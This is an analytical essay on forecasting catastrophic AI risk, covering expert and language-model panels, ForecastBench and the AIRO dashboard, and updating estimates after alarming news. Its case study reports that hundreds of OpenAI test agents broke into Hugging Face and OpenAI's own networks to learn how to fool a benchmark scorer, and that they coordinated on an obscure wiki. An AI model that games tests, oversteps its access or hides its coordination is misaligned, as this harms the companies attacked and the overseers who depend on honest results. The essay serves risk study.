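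The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of such an epidemic. The organisers then described thirteen capabilities that language models might have by the first quarter of 2026, and asked for the risk if models had each one. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median rose to 1.5% if models could do this. Some other capabilities raised it by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers. At a constant rate, 0.3% a year means one such epidemic every 330 years or so on average, and 1.5% means one about every 67 years.

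The organisers asked about safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if two measures were in place. First, AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models' weights private and protect those models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving forbidden help. Second, companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures would together remove about nine-tenths of the increase caused by AI.

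The experts didn't estimate how far safeguards would reduce the risk in the virology-test scenario, although summaries often place the 0.4% next to the 1.5%. The reduction from safeguards also depends on every leading model staying closed. If a developer released the weights of an equally capable model, attackers could run it without the safeguards.

### When the condition comes true

Most participants expected language models to match the best virology team only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched that team. According to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, o3 answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

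A conditional forecast is a commitment about what to believe if the condition comes true. The median of 0.3% already took into account that models might reach this level in time:

0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × x

Here, c is the probability that language models would pass the test by early 2026, and x is the risk if they didn't. The equation is only approximate for medians. If c was 5%, x was about 0.24%. Because x can't be negative, c was at most 20%, which is consistent with most of the panel expecting the result after 2030. Once o3 matched the team, c was 1 and the estimate became 1.5%. A government that had promised to act if the risk passed 1% a year would have had to act on the day of the test result, even though no expert had changed an answer.

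The new estimate still needs checking with the experts. An expert who expected the test to last until the 2030s may have pictured a system far more capable than o3, able to guide a beginner through every stage of the work. In that case, o3 met the written condition without being the system the expert feared, which lowers the estimate. But the early result is also evidence that AI is progressing faster than the panel thought, so by 2028 models may have gained more abilities than the scenario described, which raises the estimate.

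The increases for different capabilities can't simply be multiplied either, because a model that passes one virology test will probably pass others. Two results that would each raise the risk fivefold on their own do not raise it 25-fold together.

Testing how people perform in a laboratory comes closer to measuring the harm than testing answers to questions. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps beginners with molecular biology tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about the trial. The respondents predicted the results, then learned them and reconsidered their estimates of biological risk. This lets experts say whether a result means what they expected it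 to mean when they made the conditional forecast.

### Panels made of language models

Few experts have time to update their estimates after every new result. Filling in one of Murray and colleagues' risk models takes a human panel up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and averaged the answers. Compared with the human experts, the simulated ones expected much less help from an AI system that had mastered a set of hacking puzzles.

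In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran the whole Delphi method with language models. Five personas, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, replaced the experts, and another copy of the model wrote the summary between rounds. Since nobody knows the true values of most risk factors, they first tested the panels on something measurable. They showed the panels how well various AI systems had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks, left out one result, and asked the panels to estimate it.

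For the two leading models in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was 0.91 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. The estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other results.

One of these correlations, for the benchmark BountyBench, overstates the panels' accuracy. BountyBench covers finding, exploiting and patching software flaws, and AI systems are much better at patching than at finding. Simply predicting the average for each type of task would give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels reached only about 0.71.

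The panels' ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two benchmarks. The panels' estimates therefore depended on information about the named systems, which is reasonable, but no such information exists for a new kind of attack. The benchmark results also did not include any rare events.

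Lorenz and Fritz next repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, about the chance that criminals with AI help could develop malware, two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. In the other two studies, on ransomware and melting ice sheets, the models stayed close to the humans on most probabilities, but some of the quantities came out very differently:

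| Median estimate | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, with the most capable AI | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group, with the most capable AI | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2050, high warming | 120 mm | about 65 mm | about 65 mm |

In a model that multiplies factors, the first two differences alone would make the expected damage thirteen times as high with Opus 4.1's estimates as with the human experts'.

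On both models, four of the five personas misread a question about ransom payments. The worksheet listed the average payment as $550,000 and the share of victims who pay as 30%. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, and the human experts read it that way, but these personas multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. In the second round, the one Opus 4.1 persona that had read the question correctly cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 after the summary showed it to be an outlier. Once Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

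Giving the personas different careers did little to make them independent, so five personas on one model are closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five. In the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before the feedback and 0.5 after it. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before the feedback and 4.4 after it.

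### Parity with superforecasters

The strongest evidence that language models forecast well comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. As Epoch AI explains, the questions are about events that have not yet happened, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Some come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and others are generated from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

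In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The most accurate system, from the company Cassi AI, combined several language models with web searches. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

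The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 41% of the time. This result is not clear evidence of a difference, but it doesn't establish that the two are equally accurate either. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were lower, at 0.14 to 0.16.

Another weakness is that the superforecasters last answered in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI systems. It says this method becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep being updated while the human forecasts they are compared with do not. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters'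 predictions.

Another problem with market questions is that forecasters can see the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 ForecastBench forecasters in August 2026 and found that none had reliably beaten the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system could do well on these questions by staying near the price, but no comparable price exists for an AI catastrophe.

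Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes four quarterly contests, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, in which professional forecasters outscored bots, and a newer leaderboard on which the professionals still led every individual bot. Conditional questions seem harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in Forecasting Research Institute tests about a year earlier, language models did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers interviewed for the post thought the models had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters.

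Even if AI systems fully matched human forecasters, they would only be as good as people whose long-term forecasts nobody can yet score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far tend to be those with the shortest deadlines.

### AIRO

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which language models forecast catastrophes. The panel consists of the four eligible models that score highest on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Each model family can have only one model on the panel. At launch, the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The headline figure is the unweighted median of their answers.

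As in the LEAP survey, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, so the two sets of forecasts can stand side by side:

| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI: LEAP experts | | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause: AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any cause: LEAP experts | | | 4.2% | 10% |

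Almost all of the difference between the two panels is about AI. Subtracting the AI figure for 2050 from the figure for any cause leaves 2.5% for other causes in AIRO and 2.2% in LEAP, though subtracting medians gives only a rough answer.

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so those two add up to 12%. Neither can exceed 7.5%, so both are at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agreed, while Opus 5's forecast was at most a third of any other model's.

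This makes the headline figure depend on which models qualify. If a new model replaced one of the middle two and gave the same estimate as Opus 5, the median would drop from 6% to between 3% and 4.5%, although the danger had not changed. Such replacements are almost certain, because the rule always picks the top-scoring models. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, later gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%. If the dashboard's figure had fallen from 6%, an observer would need to know whether the models had responded to news, changed their answers at random or been replaced.

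AIRO also estimates how faster progress would change the risk. Each model forecasts the top score on the Capabilities Index six months ahead, then estimates the risk if the score reaches the 75th percentile of that forecast. Under that condition, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would bring 0.47% to about 0.67%. The LEAP experts' estimates varied far more with the pace of progress, but their slow and rapid scenarios are also much further apart than AIRO's. The smaller change in AIRO therefore doesn't show that the models give progress less weight. It also depends on the kind of conditional question that language models have had difficulty answering.

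### What a panel of models can be trusted with

Language models are cheap and fast, and fatigue doesn't limit how many questions they can answer. A human Delphi study usually takes three to four months, whereas Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware study with GPT-5.1 in five minutes for $1.69. An organiser can also remove a piece of evidence and run the panel again to see how much the estimate depended on it, which is impossible with human experts because they can't forget what they have read on request. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the ice-sheet panel observations made after the original study, its medians fell by 11% to 28%.

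Adding models does much less to cancel errors than adding independent experts would, because the models learned from much of the same text. If the errors of n equally accurate forecasters have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. Four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Sixty people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 4.7. Both correlations are invented, and nobody has measured them for forecasts of catastrophe. AIRO's reliance on two companies makes a high one more likely.

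The shared text also includes published estimates of AI risk. A model may have been trained on LEAP's 2%, the higher probabilities given by AI researchers and the arguments about both, and its answer could be little more than an average of those estimates. Agreement between a human panel and an AI panel would then add almost no evidence. Experts read each other's estimates too, and they may later consult AIRO before they answer LEAP. Organisers could test for copying by giving the models invented figures presented as published estimates and checking whether their forecasts move towards them.

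Models also estimate risks that their own developers might cause. AIRO's highest forecast came from an OpenAI model and its lowest from an Anthropic one, but its questions cover AI from every developer, so the spread doesn't show that models favour their own developers. Bias would be a greater danger if the dashboard could trigger a pause, because the companies that would have to stop work also train the forecasting models. A small change in how a model is trained to discuss AI risk could move the median unintentionally. A partial test is to ask each model about incidents caused by named developers and check whether it gives its own developer a lower risk than the other models do.

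The written reasons given with each estimate are a weaker safeguard than they seem. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and language models always supply an explanation. But when Lorenz and Fritz sorted the reasons in the ransomware study into eleven patterns, the patterns accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the question already explained. Opus 4.1's written reasons never mentioned the $165,000 starting point that had lowered its ransom estimates.

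On this evidence, language models can estimate the many ordinary factors in a risk model and identify which ones matter most. Human experts should check the influential factors for which different base models give different estimates, such as the number of criminal groups. They should also check some factors for which the estimates are similar, because GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 misread the ransom question in the same way.

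## How should a vivid but unverified report change the estimate?

A panel's estimate, whether from people or language models, records what the forecasters believed on the day they answered. When alarming news arrives later, often unverified, the organisers have to decide how much to change the estimate. Of two such stories about AI, from 2023 and 2026, one was discredited within hours and the other proved worse than it first looked.

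### A drone and a break-in

At a military aviation summit in London on 23 and 24 May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone being trained in simulation. It earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes forbade a strike. Hamilton said that the drone "killed" the operator to get its points and, when the trainers penalised that, destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the summit, published his account on its website, and Vice and other outlets repeated it.

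Vice corrected the story three times in less than eleven hours. On the evening of 1 June, it added quotation marks around "killed" to show that nobody had died. Soon after midnight, it added the air force's denial that it had run any such simulation. At 7:30 am, it reported that Hamilton "misspoke" and that the drone came from a thought experiment devised outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) cites a BBC report that several defence and AI experts had doubted the story from the start. Hamilton still maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

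On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems, which host AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events in the attack but did not know which model had powered the agent. It guessed that the model was either a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an openly available one that had no rules.

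Five days later, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to its own models. It had been testing their hacking skills on the ExploitGym benchmark, and it said they had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the two companies' first accounts of the break-in differed materially. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), news spread in late July that the agents had also got into a second company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face then clarified that they had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured, and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact.

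The AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research, the outside investigators, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. Forlini (2026) summarised it, along with a 37-page report from OpenAI, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and 700 had joined the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators also corrected the reported motive. The agents could already produce answers to the test, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

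| | Disclosure, 16 July | Attribution, 21 July | Verification, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an attack happen? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whose agents? | Unknown | OpenAI's, during a test | OpenAI's, during a test |
| Scale | Over 17,000 logged events | At least two models | About 700 agents |
| Motive | Unknown | To get the test solutions | To learn how to fool the scorer |

OpenAI said in its July post that its own security team had discovered the activity. According to its August report, the first alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed its data.

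*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day outside investigation at OpenAI that covered only events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own internal networks, but CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that this fell outside the dates for which the investigators had data. No independent party has publicly assessed the attack on OpenAI's networks.

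The attack was never in doubt, but the forecasts it was relevant to changed. On 16 July it looked like evidence about criminals using AI. From 21 July it was evidence about developers losing control of their own agents. A forecaster who had raised the probability of criminal use should then have reversed most of that increase and raised the probability of loss of control.

### Why a story can move people too far

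In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called availability. In one experiment, people heard a list of men's and women's names that included slightly more names of one sex but more famous names of the other. Of 99 people asked which sex had appeared more often, 80 wrongly picked the one with the more famous names.

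Availability, or judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, often works because common things are usually easy to recall. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked Americans how many people in the country died each year from each of 41 causes. The respondents overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimated deaths from undramatic ones such as asthma and diabetes.

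A detailed report can also raise an estimate by naming possibilities that a general question doesn't mention. Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Students in their study estimated that natural causes account for 58% of deaths, but when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the shares added up to 73%. This increase is called the unpacking effect. Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) found that people would pay an average of $14.12 for flight insurance against terrorism but $12.03 for flight insurance against death from any cause.

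Professionals make similar errors with probabilities as small as those of rare AI incidents. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting congress. One group put the average chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of such a suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland at 0.47%, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

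Unpacking can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that naming unusual examples can reduce the judged probability. A rise can also be justified. Someone who had never considered that hundreds of test agents might cooperate learns of a real route to harm from the report, though a thought experiment could have taught them the same thing. Someone who had already allowed for that route should not count it again because a newspaper describes it.

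Fear can also make people insensitive to how likely something is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named probability neglect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. Other respondents, asked about losing $20 instead, would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The payments were hypothetical, but people who would pay nearly as much to avoid a 1% danger as a 99% one may demand a pause at either probability.

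Timur Kuran and Sunstein (1999) described how such reactions spread through an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. Others go along so as not to seem careless. Kuran and Sunstein's evidence came from case histories, including the alarm over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, and nobody can know how those cases would have gone without the cascade.

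One part of the process has been easier to reproduce in the laboratory. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) had students take turns privately drawing a ball from one of two urns, without knowing which, and then announcing which urn they thought it was. If the first two students agreed, the third student's best choice was to repeat their guess, whatever his or her own ball suggested. Most students in that position did so, and some groups agreed on the wrong urn.

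Most direct tests have not found that vivid details distort judgement by themselves. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson (1982) reviewed experiments that gave people the same information in vivid and dull versions, and found that the version usually made little difference. Individual cases did tend to influence people more than statistics did, but the two differ in more than vividness. In experiments by Rebecca Collins and colleagues (1988), people expected a vivid message to be more persuasive even though it did not change their judgements.

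An exception is a mock drunk-driving trial that Robert Reyes and colleagues published in 1980. In the dull version the defendant knocked a bowl to the floor, and in the vivid one he knocked a bowl of guacamole onto a white carpet. Readers' verdicts were about the same at first. Two days later, those who had read vivid evidence against him leaned further towards guilt, perhaps because they remembered it better. An organiser therefore has no good reason to deduct a fixed amount for vividness, and waiting a day or two will not necessarily remove its effect.

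People can also keep relying on a story after it has been retracted. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint to explain the smoke. In the same way, someone might remember that the air force denied the drone story and still draw on it when judging how military AI behaves.

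### Did the event happen?

The correct update starts with the report itself. Suppose that a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening this year. A report then appears that would have been 80% likely if the event had happened and 10% likely if it had not. In 1,000 such years, the event happens in 50 and produces 40 true reports. In the other 950 years there are 95 false reports. The probability that the event happened, given the report, is

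40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

The report is eight times as likely if the event happened as if it did not, so its likelihood ratio is 8. That is strong evidence, but the event probably still did not happen, because such events are rare.

The estimate depends much more on how often false reports appear than on how often real events are reported. If real events always produced a report, the estimate would rise only from 30% to 34%. If false reports appeared in 1% of the years without an event instead of 10%, it would rise to 81%. A forecaster should therefore spend most of the effort on how such a story could arise if it were untrue. A hypothetical example described at a conference can easily be mistaken for a real event when a blog post repeats it. Companies rarely announce break-ins that did not happen, and even more rarely claim responsibility for break-ins they did not commit, so Hugging Face's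 and OpenAI's statements deserved far more weight than Hamilton's.

A single report can also contain claims with stronger evidence than others. Hugging Face had direct evidence of the intrusion in its logs. The claim that an AI agent had run the whole attack was an inference from the pattern of actions, and the claim about the model's origin was a guess.

A denial is also evidence. If the air force was twice as likely to deny a false story as a true one, its denial should have cut the estimate from 30% to about 17%. Hamilton's retraction was stronger evidence. He was the story's only source, so once he withdrew it, the estimate should have returned to roughly the original 5%.

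Repetition adds little when every report goes back to the same person. Treating five articles about the drone as independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise the estimate from 5% to 99.9%. But if the later four copied the first, they would have appeared whether or not the story was true, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at the 30% supported by the first article alone.

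People often miss the difference between repeated and independent reports. Sami Yousif and colleagues (2019) found that several articles citing one source convinced readers about as much as several citing different sources. Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues (2022) found that readers did give independent sources more weight when the experiment made their independence clear. It may therefore help to tell a panel where each report came from. For the July attack, Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's records were separate sources. The analysis by METR and Redwood added independent judgement, but it relied on records that OpenAI supplied.

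### What does it say about the rate?

An event that has happened once may be more frequent than people thought. To work out how much more, a forecaster can describe the uncertainty about the yearly rate with a gamma distribution, which acts like an imaginary record of a events in b years and has an average of a/b. After k more events in t more years, the average becomes

(a + k) / (b + t)

A forecaster's starting belief might be equivalent to having seen half an event in ten years, or 0.05 a year. As in the example above, this implies about a 5% chance of at least one event in the coming year. If one confirmed event occurs that year, the estimate rises to 1.5/11, or 0.136 a year. If none occurs, it falls to 0.5/11, or 0.045 a year.

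After an unverified report, the forecaster has to average the two results:

0.30 × 0.136 + 0.70 × 0.045 ≈ 0.072

Counting the report as 0.3 of an event gives the same answer. The estimate should rise by less than half at this stage, although confirmation would nearly triple it. If the report proves false, the estimate falls to 0.045, slightly lower than before the report appeared, because another year has passed without an event.

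The size of the change also depends on how firm the estimate was. A belief as firm as one based on five events in 100 years has the same average of 0.05 a year, but one confirmed event in the next year raises it only to 6/101, or 0.059. Two forecasters who gave the same average before the news can therefore reasonably disagree after it, and an organiser who recorded only their averages could not predict the disagreement.

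News coverage can also distort the estimates, because it selects the events that happened. Suppose a panel tracks 100 kinds of incident and expects each at a rate of 0.05 a year. In a typical year five of them occur, and the estimates for those five rise to 0.136. The estimates for the other 95 should fall to 0.045, which keeps the expected total at five incidents a year. If the panel revises only the five in the headlines, it will conclude that AI has become more dangerous, even though the year matched its prediction.

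The organisers should also define the category of incident before a report arrives. Nobody had a record of attacks by hundreds of cooperating test agents on a company that hosts AI models, because nobody had thought to define that category. When the definition is written after the event, the narrower it is, the more surprising the event looks.

### Does it bear on far worse events?

An incident should raise the estimated chance of a catastrophe only if it was more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. If the rate of one kind of incident nearly triples, the chance of a catastrophe rises in proportion only if catastrophes are a fixed share of such incidents.

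Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 2% chance, as the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did. The forecaster thinks the incident had a 10% chance of happening this year if a catastrophe is coming and a 4.9% chance otherwise, which together give the 5% used above. A confirmed incident would then raise the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 4%. An unverified report with a 30% chance of being true would raise it from 2% to about 2.5%. If the incident was equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, even confirmation would leave the estimate at 2%.

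The 10% and 4.9% are invented, and nobody can measure them, so most disagreement about a confirmed incident will be at this step. Experts on the Institute's panel had already named cyberattacks among the most likely ways for AI to cause a smaller disaster. Those who had expected such an attack learned less from the one in July than those who had thought it far-fetched.

The attack did limited damage, which makes it harder to interpret. Pueyo (2026), in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, asks whether people should feel more scared because an AI did what pessimists had feared, or safer because everyone is still alive. A near miss can justify both reactions. The rate of disasters is the rate of dangerous incidents multiplied by the chance that one of them ends in disaster, and a near miss raises our estimate of the rate of incidents while lowering our estimate of that chance.

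Suppose that dangerous incidents were expected at a rate of 0.05 a year and that a tenth of them were expected to end in disaster, giving one disaster every 200 years. After one harmless incident, the estimated incident rate rises to 0.136 a year. If the estimate of a tenth carried as much weight as having seen one disaster in ten incidents, it falls to one in eleven. Together, the new estimates give one disaster about every 80 years, so the near miss is bad news overall. If incidents were already known to be common, one more would hardly change the estimated rate, and its harmless end would be mildly reassuring.

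How reassuring the incident is depends on why it ended well. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it, which counts in favour of its defences. But the agents also had a narrow goal. According to Forlini, a Hugging Face engineer found that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they ran it in a mode that only simulates the result. If the damage was small partly because the agents were not trying to cause any, the outcome is weak evidence about what would happen with agents that were.

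Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found that people tend to be too easily reassured by near misses. They asked students and NASA staff, among others, to judge the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that near misses made people more cautious when the description stressed how close the damage had come. An organiser's wording of a near miss could therefore raise or lower a panel's estimate.

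A probability can still be small after a large and correct update. A swarm of small earthquakes can make a large one many times more likely and still leave its probability below 1%, as happened before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009.

### When counts rise without more danger

After the first report of a new kind of incident, others usually follow. Anthropic and Meta disclosed within days of the Hugging Face news that their models had also reached outside networks during internal tests, according to CBS News. Researchers later found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents, some about how to cheat on tests, on an obscure German wiki that the agents had started using in May. Counting incidents by announcement date would have shown a surge after July, but some of those incidents had happened earlier.

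The number of incidents on record is the product of three things:

amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents that become public

Only the middle factor measures how dangerous the systems are in use. If use and the share of incidents that become public both double, the count quadruples even though the systems are no more dangerous.

The share of incidents that becomes public may be low. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation, untested in court, that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators about more than 80. If so, about a third were public, and publishing the rest would roughly triple the public count even if no new incidents occurred. The 80 also include events much milder than the July attack.

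Growth in use can have an equally large effect. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 reported AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. If the total number of people using AI also tripled, reported incidents per user fell by almost half. ChatGPT is a crude stand-in for all AI systems, and the result would change again if each person also used AI more.

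An analyst can reduce these errors by recording incidents by the date they happened, dividing the number of incidents by a measure of use, and separately counting incidents too severe to hide. A death is harder to leave unreported than a failed test, so the count of severe incidents is more reliable, but it takes longer to show a change because these incidents are rarer.

Forecasters who rely on the public count of incidents could also underestimate the risk, because that count could stay flat if companies became more secretive while their systems became more dangerous.

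### How to question a panel after the news

The organisers should record each expert's estimate, and how much evidence it rests on, before any news arrives, because people remember their earlier forecasts badly. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of different outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to things they believed had happened. A written record lets the organisers compare the new estimate with what the expert originally said, though it does not make the new estimate any better.

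When a report appears, the panel can estimate separately how likely it is to be verified and what it would imply. On 17 July 2026, for example, an organiser could have asked experts for the probability that someone would identify the source of the attack by the end of August, and the probability that the source was an AI developer. The organiser could also have asked how likely a similar attack would be within a year if the source was a developer, and how likely if it was a criminal. The experts would then have stated what they thought a developer's involvement implied before OpenAI came forward.

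The first two questions would have resolved within a week. After a few dozen stories, the organisers would know how well their panel judges early reports and how often each kind of report turns out to be false. They could then replace assumed figures, such as the 10% above, with measured ones. The evidence for splitting up a judgement is mixed. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong (1994) found that it improved estimates of very uncertain quantities but could worsen estimates of familiar ones. Their experiments did not concern breaking news.

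Better evidence supports having experts give their first answers privately, as Delphi, SHELF and IDEA all do. Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students the same factual questions several times. When students could see each other's answers, the answers moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate, and the students became more confident. After an alarming report, experts will already have read each other's reactions online, so a private questionnaire cannot make their answers fully independent.

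Asking people again later has also improved accuracy in tests, though mostly on ordinary facts. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) had people guess quantities such as the share of the world's airports that are in the US, twice each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either alone. Asking again immediately gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking a second person, and asking again three weeks later gave about a third. In the IARPA forecasting competition, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found that people who updated often and in small steps were more accurate, although this may be a habit of better forecasters rather than the cause of their accuracy.

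A later estimate may be no better than an earlier one, because concern can fade while the evidence stays the same. Justin Gallagher (2014) found that the number of Americans with flood insurance rose by about 9% after a flood in their community, then returned to its old level over about nine years. The increase was a third as large in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with flooded ones. If a panel's estimate drops three months after an incident, the organisers should ask the experts what they have learned since the earlier estimate, and keep that estimate if they have learned nothing new.

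They can also add a question about an unrelated danger. Eric Johnson and Tversky (1983) found that reading about one tragic death raised people's estimates of many other risks, including those unlike the one in the story. If a panel's figure for asteroid strikes rises along with its figure for AI, part of the increase probably reflects mood.

Measuring whether the July attack moved expert opinion requires asking the same people the same questions before and after it. The Forecasting Research Institute has answers from before the attack, since its survey of major AI risks closed on 10 June, five weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. AIRO, which the institute intends to track changes in close to real time, opened only on 11 September. The threefold difference between the experts' 2% for a catastrophe by 2050 and AIRO's 6% at launch may not reflect a change over the summer, because the two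 numbers come from different forecasters. Hubinger's post can't show a change either, because it gave no earlier figure. Harford wondered whether the post drew a strong reaction because it followed the attack, but that would explain how readers responded to Hubinger's estimate, not how he arrived at it.

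## How do other fields act on probabilities of rare disasters?

Astronomers, volcanologists, seismologists, aid agencies, and regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have all had to work out what probability should trigger each action and who makes the final decision.

### Asteroids

Two international groups share the work on asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observatories that track them, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that might deflect one. They proposed three thresholds to the United Nations in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report* (2017):

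| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Impact within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any period |
| Prepare people on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | 20 years |
| Start planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | 50 years |

The groups describe 1% as a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late.

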